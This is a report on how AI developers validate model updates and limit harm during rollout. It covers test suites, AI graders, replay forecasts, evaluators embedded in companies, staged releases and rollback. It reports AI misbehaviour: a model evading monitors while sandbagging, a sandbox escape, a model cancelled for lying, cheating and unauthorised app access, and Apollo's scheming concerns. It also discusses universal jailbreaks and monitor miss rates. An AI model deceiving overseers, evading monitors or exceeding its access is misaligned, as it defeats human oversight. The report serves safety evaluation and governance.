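OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes one such suite, which contains jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that testers found in earlier periods. OpenAI reran them on Astra and then attacked the model with its newest automated red-teaming tools. It needed both steps because developers may train a new model to resist exactly the attacks in the old suite.

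*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes customer-service agents that had to pass tests in simulated conversations before serving real customers. A batch of 100 conversations ran in under ten minutes. The tests caught declines in behaviour, failed attempts to use tools, and a server setup that lacked the component for reading the model's tool requests. Faults like the missing component affect so many conversations that 100 are plenty to find them.

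Most of the engineering work went into connecting the simulator to the company's systems. The simulator replaced any tool that could change something, such as a customer's order, with an imitation that returned plausible answers, so the tests could not show whether the real tool was slow, kept the wrong records or had unwanted side effects.

A standing test suite mostly finds faults that somebody has already thought of. OpenAI's suite in April 2025 had no test for sycophancy, so running it faster would only have let OpenAI release the sycophantic version of GPT-4o sooner. Developers can reduce this weakness by adding a test for every fault that users find, as Anthropic did after Claude produced stray characters.

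### Automated auditing

One person grading 30,000 answers at one minute each would need more than 12 working weeks. AI models can grade answers, hold test conversations with the candidate, and search the results for problems nobody listed.

Researchers check such graders by having people judge a sample of the same answers. Raw agreement can mislead. If 1 answer in 100 is harmful, a grader that calls every answer safe agrees with people 99% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

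κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the grader that approves everything scores 0.

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) compared an AI grader with three researchers, who judged 50 answers to difficult requests without seeing the grader's verdicts. The grader matched the researchers' majority view on 84% of the answers (kappa 0.71), while the researchers agreed with one another more closely (kappa 0.95). The grader did worse on ambiguous requests. It tended to accept answers that added caveats but still gave a definite conclusion, when people wanted the model to ask a question or decline to answer.

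*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) reports better results from brain-imaging research. A manual check of 272 automated verdicts confirmed 96%, with a kappa of 0.94. The 11 disagreements were all about degree, and the automated graders had mostly been too strict. Brain-imaging claims may be easier to check than a model's judgement. The reviewers also seem to have been able to see the automated verdicts during the check, which makes agreement more likely.

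The direction of a grader's errors matters as much as their number, because a strict grader wastes time while a lenient one can clear a bad update. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) lists other known biases. Graders can favour an answer because of its position or length, and the order of the marking criteria can change the verdict. If an update makes a chatbot wordier, a grader that favours long answers may record an improvement. A tester can detect position bias by showing the grader each pair of answers in both orders and counting how often the verdict changes.

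Many automated audits also rely on reading the model's reasoning, which may be getting less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told Astra to do badly on a test, it could do so without OpenAI's monitors detecting it. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring.

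#### Auditing the tests

An AI model can also look for mistakes in the tests themselves, such as a wrong answer key. This work can finish before the new version exists, so it doesn't delay validation, and it can keep a broken test from using up days of an evaluator's short access period. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) compared an automated audit of a biology benchmark with 24 problems that experts had found. The audit exactly matched 17 to 20 of them, depending on which AI model compared the two lists, and at least 23 counting partial matches. Such an audit may also flag sound tests, so someone still has to check each flagged test before changing it.

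### Smaller test sets

A developer can shorten a large test by running only part of it. Using earlier versions' results, the developer picks a few hundred questions whose results closely tracked the full score, then uses the new version's results on those questions to predict its full score. If 5,000 questions take 50 hours, 250 take two and a half hours.

Testing on fewer questions takes less time but predicts a model's score less precisely. For a model that gets 80% right, a random sample of 250 questions has a margin of error of about five percentage points, compared with about one for 5,000. Careful selection can narrow the margin, partly by leaving out questions that every earlier version answered correctly, since those don't help tell the versions apart.

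An update may cause failures on questions that every earlier version answered correctly, and a small test set that keeps few of those questions can miss the problem. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 questions in the full set concern kidney disease, every earlier version got them all right, and the small set keeps two. If the new version gets 20 of the 50 wrong, the small set shows at most two new failures, which look like chance. The full score falls by only 0.4 points, but breaking the full results down by topic shows that the score on kidney questions has fallen from 100% to 60%.

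Williams and colleagues ran into a related problem at OpenAI when they used earlier models to predict a later one. They worked out how scores on OpenAI's difficult-prompt tests had related to real rates of misbehaviour in earlier GPT-5 models, and applied the same relation to GPT-5.4. They then compared this method with replaying real conversations, for nine kinds of prohibited content. Replay was more accurate in all four categories where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only two of the five where it had changed less. A relation learned from old versions is therefore least reliable when the new version differs most from them.

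Small test sets are useful for choosing between early candidates, when a developer may have dozens and will discard most of them. On the final version, the full automated set often adds no time, because it can run while the experts are working.

### Replaying past conversations

In replay, a developer gives a candidate version the conversations that users had with its predecessor and measures how often the candidate misbehaves. This lets the developer learn some things before release that it would otherwise learn from users. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company has to build the system only once and can then reuse the same graders with fresh conversations, whereas traditional tests need new prompts and far more manual work.

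OpenAI's median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate of some misbehaviour was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast was 15 or about 7 in 100,000. The worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. In these experiments OpenAI could not expect to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a chatbot that sends 10 million messages a day would still produce 50 faulty ones.

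A developer can estimate how far to trust a forecast by replaying conversations through the version that is already live. The model and the users' messages are the same as in real use, so any difference in the rates must come from the replay system or from chance. Williams and colleagues did this with GPT-5.4. Their worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21 if the replay system had copied the live product perfectly.

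The choice of conversations also matters. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's life than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI changed the system prompt. Williams and colleagues used conversations from a long period, and later concluded that the most recent ones might have been better. They also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and everything sent through the API, so a company that uses the model through the API can't assume that these forecasts apply to its own users.

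OpenAI has also used the method on unreleased agents. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its employees, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In an earlier simulation, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

OpenAI presents replay as an addition to red-teaming and other tests of rare dangers. A developer that replaced those tests with replay would finish sooner but lose the evidence about those dangers.

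### Testing during training

Except for auditing the tests, the methods above can't start until there is a candidate version. Evaluators could begin weeks earlier by testing checkpoints while training continues. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues for this partly because it would save time. Testing a final version delays its release for as long as the tests take. Apollo calls this delay the biggest practical objection to such tests, and expects tests that run alongside training to cause none.

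The other part of the case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo thinks a final version could conceal scheming if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning is too obscure for people to predict what it would do in other situations. An earlier checkpoint might show the tendency openly, before further training taught the model to hide it. Apollo is very uncertain about this but considers it likely.

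Early testing also fits Marius Hobbhahn's view that a model can do damage before its release. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post quoted by Axios. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the break-in at Hugging Face as an example. The incident arose too early in development for tests of a final version to have prevented it. A misaligned model used inside an AI company might also sabotage the training of its successor.

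If Hobbhahn is right, a company that measures its risk window only from public release starts too late. It should also measure from when its own staff or agents first use the model. Since the break-in, OpenAI has moved one check earlier, so its most capable models must pass an alignment evaluation before anyone at the company can use them.

Apollo describes three kinds of assessment, which differ in what the developer has to share.

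| Assessment | What the evaluator receives | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tests | Answers and reasoning from checkpoints | A bad tendency that appears during training and later disappears from view |
| Data inspection | Training examples, reward signals and records of the model's attempts | Whether training rewarded the bad behaviour |
| Process review | A log of what the developer noticed and what it changed in response | Whether the developer removed the cause or only the visible signs |

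In the simplest arrangement, an evaluator sends a fixed set of tests, and the developer runs them on its own checkpoints and returns the results. Apollo thinks developers could start doing this immediately. The evaluator learns more with direct access, because it can follow up on strange results. Apollo suggests starting data inspection with a small slice, such as the training data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently.

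Process reviews address a fault that the other two could miss. Suppose a developer sees alarming reasoning in a checkpoint and trains the model on examples of more pleasant reasoning. Each such repair may be sensible, but many of them together in effect train the model to produce reasoning that looks harmless, and clean test results then become weak evidence that the model is safe. Nobody yet knows how much of this training it takes to make the results unreliable.

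Apollo concedes that nobody has seen a scheming model emerge in ordinary training, so it isn't clear how to test for one even with full access. Apollo also plans to carry out these assessments itself, so it has an interest in making them standard. Its claim about delay is a prediction and covers only the testing. A serious finding could still delay a release, and should.

#### When the tested checkpoint is not the released model

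The main objection to early testing is that the model may change afterwards. Evaluators receive checkpoints from different stages of development. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, a near-final checkpoint of GPT-5.4 and a "representative final checkpoint" of GPT-5.5. Apollo found more strategic deception in the Opus 4 snapshot than in any other leading model it had studied by then, but only a further test could show whether this was also true of the model Anthropic released.

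Results from early versions are still useful. If evaluators find a fault, they can test for it again in the final version. A clean result is weaker evidence, because later training may introduce faults. Evaluators can therefore test both early and final versions, as they did with OpenAI's o3. They received early checkpoints and then the final candidates, according to OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025).

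The second stage of the 12-day plan is the four days of confirming tests. The experts should repeat every test that found a fault, every test of a behaviour that later training was meant to change, and a random selection of the rest. The random selection shows whether the other early results still hold. If the repeated results in this selection differ from the early ones by more than results would differ between two runs of the same checkpoint, the experts need the extra six days.

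An evaluator testing for scheming has reason to test both checkpoints when they differ. If a model reasons about deceiving its trainers halfway through training but shows no sign of it at the end, the evaluator needs to find out whether the tendency is gone or only hidden.

### Evaluators inside the company

Testing during training is easier for evaluators who already have desks, accounts and contacts at the developer. Two companies announced such arrangements in autumn 2026.

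#### Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Its six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

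METR will publish its own assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can observe a model during training and talk directly to the people building it. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see, and no settled way to pay for them.

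#### OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations as evaluators. Their tasks, as OpenAI and the evaluators describe them, are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine safeguards, and whether anyone would notice |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far |
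| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal activity to monitor and debug training |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will publish two reports. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

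Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December for an embedded assessment pilot with OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the lab's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can read the raw reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about internal models. OpenAI can also request the removal of confidential information. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

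Critics compared these terms with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She values these conversations because employees can tell evaluators what they have missed. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for this work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

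#### What time they could save

Evaluators who already work at the company don't need three days to set up access for each version. They can do their slow work during training and confirm the results on the final version. They can also analyze strange results faster because they can ask the engineer who ran the test, whereas an outsider may spend days working out whether the model or the test is at fault.

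Some of OpenAI's conditions reintroduce delays. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, but OpenAI decides each request. If every request took two days and the evaluator could not continue without an answer, two requests would add more time than early setup had saved.

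Better access also lets evaluators ask harder questions, which take longer to answer. METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving took 11 weeks. These programmes exist mainly to learn things outsiders could not learn at all, and a company could reasonably accept a longer review in return.

### Reviews that need not wait for a release

Much of what protects users doesn't change with each update. A company's security practices, incident-handling rules and decision-making may stay the same through several versions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes examining these parts thoroughly at intervals. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review of what had changed, and automated monitoring would cover the parts that change daily, such as the API's behaviour.

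This means that releases don't have to wait for the periodic work, but an auditor's conclusion may go out of date while people still rely on it. Brundage and colleagues would therefore attach conditions to each conclusion and withdraw it automatically when one of them no longer held. For example, an auditor might conclude that a company's monitoring is adequate as long as it covers every internal agent. If the company then launched an agent without monitoring, the conclusion would lapse that day, even if the next full audit was months away.

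METR has tried a review on its own schedule. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a single month. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, so the review had no launch deadline.

### Whether any time has been saved

No one appears to have published how many days any of these methods has saved in validating a major model. *Screen Before You Serve* reports how long a batch of tests takes, but doesn't compare this with the process it replaced. OpenAI has measured how accurate its replay forecasts are, not the time they save. Apollo expects testing during training to cause no delay, but this is not a measured result. The arrangements at OpenAI are too new to have produced results, since Transluce was due to start only this month.

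A developer could measure how much time a new validation process saves by putting the same update through the old and new processes and recording when each stage starts and ends. To check whether the new process misses more faults, the developer could plant known faults in a test copy of the system without telling the testers. Suppose it plants 20, and the old process finds 17 in 23 days. If the new process finds 16 in 12 days, most of the time saved probably came from removing waiting. If it finds only nine, the developer has saved time mainly by checking less carefully. Twenty faults are too few to reveal a small drop in the share found, and planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so the developer should also compare how many faults users find after each release.

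## Limiting harm while checks are unfinished

Even a well-planned validation takes days or weeks. Until it ends, a developer can hold the release, restrict who gets the update, or release it in stages. Once people are using the update, the developer can monitor it, mitigate faults quickly, and return users to the previous version. Each option requires preparation, most of which has to be done before anyone knows whether the update has a fault.

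### Holding the release

Holding back an update keeps its faults from reaching the public. To do this under commercial pressure, a developer needs a written threshold for stopping a release and a named person with the authority to apply it. The threshold should also cover unclear evidence, because otherwise someone who wants to launch can argue that nobody has proved the danger.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI delayed Astra's release, expanded its tests, slowed its development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security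 requirements.

The further tests confirmed the suspicion. In one, Astra broke out of the protected area of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the host computer, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The release began on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement. OpenAI had not published an earlier release date, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was.

OpenAI used those weeks to strengthen and test its safeguards. In jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures compare two models, so they don't show how much Astra improved during the delay.

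A hold can also end in cancellation. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of its deception and overreach, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the model was expected to be much better at working without human assistance, where such faults matter most. OpenAI dropped the October launch without setting a new date. Customers missed the improvement but kept GPT-6 Astra.

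Extra time helps only if the developer uses it to find the cause of the failure. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, warned in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not solve the underlying problem. A developer that repairs a withheld model therefore needs new tests that it did not use in the repair.

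### Restricting access

A developer can also give an unfinished update to a few chosen users. The developer needs a way to verify who they are, a channel for them to report faults, a question the trial is meant to answer, and a condition for widening or ending the trial.

OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 because the US government asked for one. About 20 companies took part, each with the government's approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Officials were worried about the new models' cyber abilities and had not yet decided how to assess them. The public launch followed 13 days later, on 9 July, after further testing by CAISI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a White House official denied OpenAI had needed permission and said the company had decided the timing itself.

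The preview also gave outside testers more time before the public launch. Four private red-teaming organisations started work on 3 June, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). They had 36 days, and would have had 23 if OpenAI had released the model to everyone on 26 June. OpenAI mitigated everything they found before launch.

In every round of testing, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the ones the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. If OpenAI had refused to launch until nobody could find a universal jailbreak, even a much longer preview might not have been enough. OpenAI instead relied partly on finding and fixing jailbreaks after release.

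Previewing an update with a small group of approved companies can show whether it works for honest customers. OpenAI gives this as one purpose of its preview in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), because the safeguards might block legitimate work. Such a preview reveals little about misuse, because the group doesn't include attackers. For example, previewing Grok's image editing with 20 advertising agencies would probably not have shown what the public would do with it.

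Developers can restrict an ability instead of a whole model. Ordinary customers received Astra within days, but OpenAI at first limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. This approach protects the public only if the safeguards that withhold those abilities work.

### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a small share of users gets the update first, and the developer widens access as evidence comes in. In the earlier example, a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and a fault in 1 of 10,000. If users report 2% of faulty conversations, an average of about 50 faulty conversations take place before the first report, whatever share of users has the update. The table assumes that the developer needs one more day to remove the fault.

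| Share of conversations | Average time to first report | Faulty before the report | Faulty during the response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 days | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| 10% | 12 hours | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| 100% | About an hour | 50 | 1,000 | 1,050 |

Full release again affects more than 17 times as many conversations as the 1% stage. The whole difference comes from the day the developer takes to respond, so staging helps most when developers respond slowly. If the developer could respond in an hour, full release would affect about 92 conversations and the 1% stage about 50.

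#### What the example assumes

The calculation assumes that reports are independent and that staff recognise the first one at once. In practice, complaints are harder to interpret. If 1 in 10,000 conversations without a fault leads to a mistaken complaint of the same kind, the 1% stage produces about 50 mistaken complaints in the five days it takes to get one real report. Staff might reasonably wait for more evidence. If they act only after five real reports, the totals rise to 260 at the 1% stage, where five reports take 25 days to arrive, and 1,250 at full release.

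Users don't report some faults because they like them. A flattering chatbot, for example, could pass through every stage of a staged release without a complaint. Starting with a small share of users would then limit the harm only until the developer expanded the release.

The example also assumes that the fault is equally common at every stage. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, told the Science Media Centre that testing AI agents one at a time can't always predict how they behave together, and that the size of the group can change the outcome. If a fault appears only when thousands of agents interact, a 1% stage may contain too few to produce it.

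#### How long each stage should last

At a 1% share, the average wait for a report is five days. For a 95% chance of at least one report, the developer needs 149 faulty conversations, because the chance that none of them is reported is 0.98¹⁴⁹, or just under 0.05. Reaching that number takes about 15 days at a 1% share, a day and a half at 10%, and less than four hours at full release.

A developer that moves on after two days at 1% would have a 67% chance of having received no report of this rare fault. Two more days at 10% would reduce the chance of reaching full release without a report to about 1%. The 1% stage is still useful for common faults. If a fault affected 1 in 100 conversations, the first report would arrive after about an hour, with 50 people affected, and taking a day to respond would add 1,000 faulty conversations, compared with 100,000 at full release.

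Before the release starts, the developer should set a minimum length for each stage and the number of reports that would stop the release. That number should depend on the share of users who have the update. A rule to stop after five reports in one day would work at full release, where this fault produces about 20 reports a day, but it would almost never apply at a 1% share, where the fault produces one report every five days. Setting the limit as reports per 100,000 conversations avoids this problem, although at small shares the developer has to combine several days of data to get a stable rate. Each report also needs a label showing which version the user had.

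Astra's stages were much shorter than 15 days. On 3 September OpenAI gave the model to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Notebookcheck reports that the rollout reached ChatGPT Plus subscribers the next day. By 8 September Amazon's cloud customers could use it, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

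OpenAI has not published what share of use each stage covered. In the example, one day at a 1% share would produce no report 82% of the time. Besides finding rare faults, the rollout was meant to give businesses early access so that they could address vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). That head start can help defenders even if it reveals nothing about the model.

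### Monitoring

Monitoring can find faults that users don't report. To tell whether a fault has become more common, the developer needs the same measurement from the previous version. It also needs someone on duty who can stop the release without calling a meeting. If a fault appears on Friday evening and the only person who can act returns on Monday, the response takes three days instead of one. In the example, the two extra days add 2,000 faulty conversations at full release.

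Some monitors can stop a task without waiting for a person. OpenAI uses such monitors to check Astra's reasoning and actions whenever an outside customer's task involves tools. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may get a chance to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. A company that runs Astra through the API therefore has to plan for tasks that end partway through.

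Automatic monitors also miss things. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6's monitoring on deliberately difficult examples, and it caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases. The missed cyber cases matter less if an attack takes many steps, and OpenAI expects a serious cyberattack to require dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If the monitoring had an independent 19.4% chance of missing each exchange, it would miss five in a row about once in 3,600 attempts.

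A universal jailbreak removes that advantage, because a trick that works on one exchange will probably work on the next. This is one reason OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on advanced chips to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Monitoring can also weaken from one model to the next, as it did with Astra.

### Mitigating and rolling back

Once someone has recognised a fault, the quickest response is often to reduce the harm without replacing the model. The developer can switch off a feature, tighten a filter, change the system prompt, or send risky requests to an older model. Someone has to build and test these controls in advance. OpenAI puts GPT-5.6's rules on when to ask users for confirmation in the system prompt, partly so it can change them quickly.

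OpenAI has a rapid-response process for new jailbreaks, in which staff reproduce each one, judge its severity, fix it and add it to the regular tests. In OpenAI's own red-teaming, the best universal jailbreak initially let an attacker complete 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark, and after further mitigations the figure fell to zero. That result applies only to that one attack. After OpenAI had blocked the jailbreaks the UK institute reported, the institute still expected to find similar ones.

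A mitigation is also an update, so it can cause new faults. A hastily tightened filter may block people asking for urgent help. Developers can keep a short set of tests that covers emergencies and common requests, and run it before any urgent change.

Rollback removes a faulty version completely, provided the old version still works. A developer can check this by moving a small share of users back before there is any emergency. The test should answer four questions:

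- Are there enough servers to run the old version for everyone?
- Can the old version read the conversations, memories and files that the new one created?
- Does the rollback reach every platform, including other companies' cloud services?
- Which known faults will return with the old version?

When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025, the version it restored reportedly had a sycophancy problem of its own. Sometimes the old version is too dangerous to restore, for example because the update closed a security hole. The developer then has to rely on mitigation, and should know this before the release.

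Rolling back an update ends users' exposure to a fault but doesn't undo the fault's effects. If an agent has incorrectly changed 300 customer records, they will still be wrong after the rollback. The developer needs logs that show what the agent did, and ideally copies of the records from before each change. Without them, the developer may not be able to tell customers which records to check.

### How long a response may take

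How quickly a developer must respond depends on how soon harm can follow. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows one way to work this out. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The paper's example is an imaginary AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm if its safeguards failed. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

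The imaginary developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below a set threshold. A red team keeps attacking the safeguards after release. If the risk is heading towards the threshold, the developer corrects the problem within one month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

The month is an arbitrary figure. Clymer and colleagues use a model of risk to test whether it is short enough:

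R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

R is the expected harm, a is the expected number of attempts, and D is the expected damage from each success. The function f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time t. Experts estimate most of these quantities, and the red team supplies a figure for the extra time it takes to get forbidden answers past the safeguards.

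In this model, safeguards reduce risk by making attempts take longer. Suppose a novice needs 100 answers and can use five a day. Without safeguards, the work takes 20 days. If getting past the safeguards adds an average of one day per answer, it takes 120 days, and most people give up before finishing. Once a universal jailbreak appears, someone who starts that day needs only 20 days, so more people finish.

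Clymer and colleagues repeatedly simulate novices starting attempts at random times and safeguards suddenly failing, and they track how often the attempts succeed. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a one-month response is fast enough.

The three months start when the jailbreak appears, even if the developer learns of it later. If the developer took two months to notice, a one-month repair would finish just as the risk reached the threshold. OpenAI took about two months in 2026 to grasp what its agents' unauthorised activity meant. Continuous red-teaming therefore matters as much as fast repairs.

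The result also depends on assumptions that could be wrong. The simulation keeps the number and timing of attempts the same after the jailbreak appears, although publicity could attract more people. It also counts only attempts that take more than two weeks. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They acknowledge that one month is too slow if a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such fast threats as an open problem. An agent that misbehaves on its own could do damage within a single task, and only an automatic stop would then be quick enough.

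Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers practise their response before release. They could start a drill with an invented jailbreak report on a weekend and time each step until the fix reaches every platform. If the drill takes six weeks, the developer can't honestly assume a one-month response in its safety case.

### Releasing early or finishing the checks first

OpenAI defends releasing systems, learning how people use them, and improving the safeguards in response, which it calls iterative deployment. The strongest argument for it is that no test covers everything millions of people will do, so a developer can't have complete knowledge of a system before releasing it. Releasing often also keeps each change small, so faults are easier to trace and undo.

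Delay can also reduce safety. OpenAI argued that the GPT-5.6 preview kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems. Its tests suggested that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, which gave defenders an opportunity that might narrow as models improved. That opportunity narrowed less than two months after GPT-5.6's public launch, when OpenAI reported that Astra could build complete attacks. Anthropic makes a related argument that if a careful company pauses alone, it may leave development to less careful ones, which could make the world less safe.

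Critics reply that early release makes the public bear risks it did not agree to. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". Baronchelli compared releasing GPT-6.1 Astra to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison fits because OpenAI already knew about that model's faults. An update with unfinished checks is more like a car whose brakes nobody has finished testing, and few people would accept leaving the first customers to discover any faults.

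The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only a partial version because it feared misuse. It released the full model months later. In 2025 the company described this as outsized caution. Miles Brundage, who formerly led its policy research, replied that the gradual release of GPT-2 was itself iterative deployment, with lessons shared at each step. He worried that OpenAI was starting to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would delay a release. The absence of a disaster can't settle the argument, since it doesn't show whether the caution worked or was unnecessary.

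Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor. He doubted that OpenAI's new systems would differ so little. When an update brings a large new ability, as Astra did, experience with the previous version is a poor guide to what will happen.

Early release is easiest to justify when users will notice the likely faults, the harm is small and reversible, and the developer can withdraw the update quickly. A clumsy writing style meets all three conditions. But users may enjoy sycophancy and not recognize it as a fault, and help with a cyberattack can cause serious or lasting harm. For faults like these, the developer learns too little from early release, or learns it too late, to justify exposing the public to them.

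#### When the update is a repair

Delaying an update does measurable harm when the update fixes a fault that is already affecting people. Suppose the fault occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, the system handles 10 million conversations a day, and the repaired version needs ten more days of checks. Users would have 10,000 more faulty conversations during those ten days.

Suppose the repair has a 5% chance of introducing a new fault that affects 1 in 1,000 conversations. Suppose also that the ten days of checks would certainly find this fault, and that the developer would need three days to remove it after an immediate full release. If the fault exists, releasing immediately would affect 30,000 conversations, which makes the average 1,500 at a 5% chance. Releasing immediately is therefore better than waiting unless the new fault is more than about seven times as serious as the one being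 repaired.

Staging a repair can also harm users, because everyone outside the first group keeps the old fault. Five days at a 1% share would leave 4,950 faulty conversations on the old version. A developer can often mitigate the old fault first, for example by switching off the affected feature, and then finish checking the repair. Switching off the feature works only if people can do without it for ten days.

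A developer should still run its quickest tests on an urgent repair, because changing the code can expose another bug. In August 2025, Anthropic removed an old workaround that it believed it no longer needed, and the removal exposed a different bug in Claude.

#### When nobody can recall the model

The argument for finishing checks before release is strongest for models that people can download. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers. The developer can't monitor those copies, switch off a feature in them or force anyone to install a fix. Taking down the original file doesn't remove the copies, so a faulty version may stay in use indefinitely.

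In July 2025, OpenAI postponed a downloadable model for the second time in four weeks. Sam Altman wanted more time to review high-risk areas, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. A similar delay would have been harder to justify for a model on OpenAI's own servers, which the company could have released to a small share of users first and withdrawn if something went wrong.

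Staged release doesn't work in the usual way for downloadable weights, because one person in the first group can pass them to everyone else. But a developer can first offer the model through its own servers, where it can still watch for faults and withdraw the model, and then publish the weights once the agreed checks are complete. The hosted trial would miss some dangers, because users with the weights can remove the model's safeguards by training it further. The developer therefore also has to test what the model can do without those safeguards.

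## What organisations that use another company's model can do

A hospital, bank or software company that builds on another company's model has to cope with updates it did not make. The supplier's tests don't show whether the model still lists a patient's allergies in the hospital's discharge letters, or still writes dates in the format the bank's payment software accepts. The supplier usually also decides when to withdraw an old version. Bradley points out that a regulated laboratory is still responsible for revalidating its own system.

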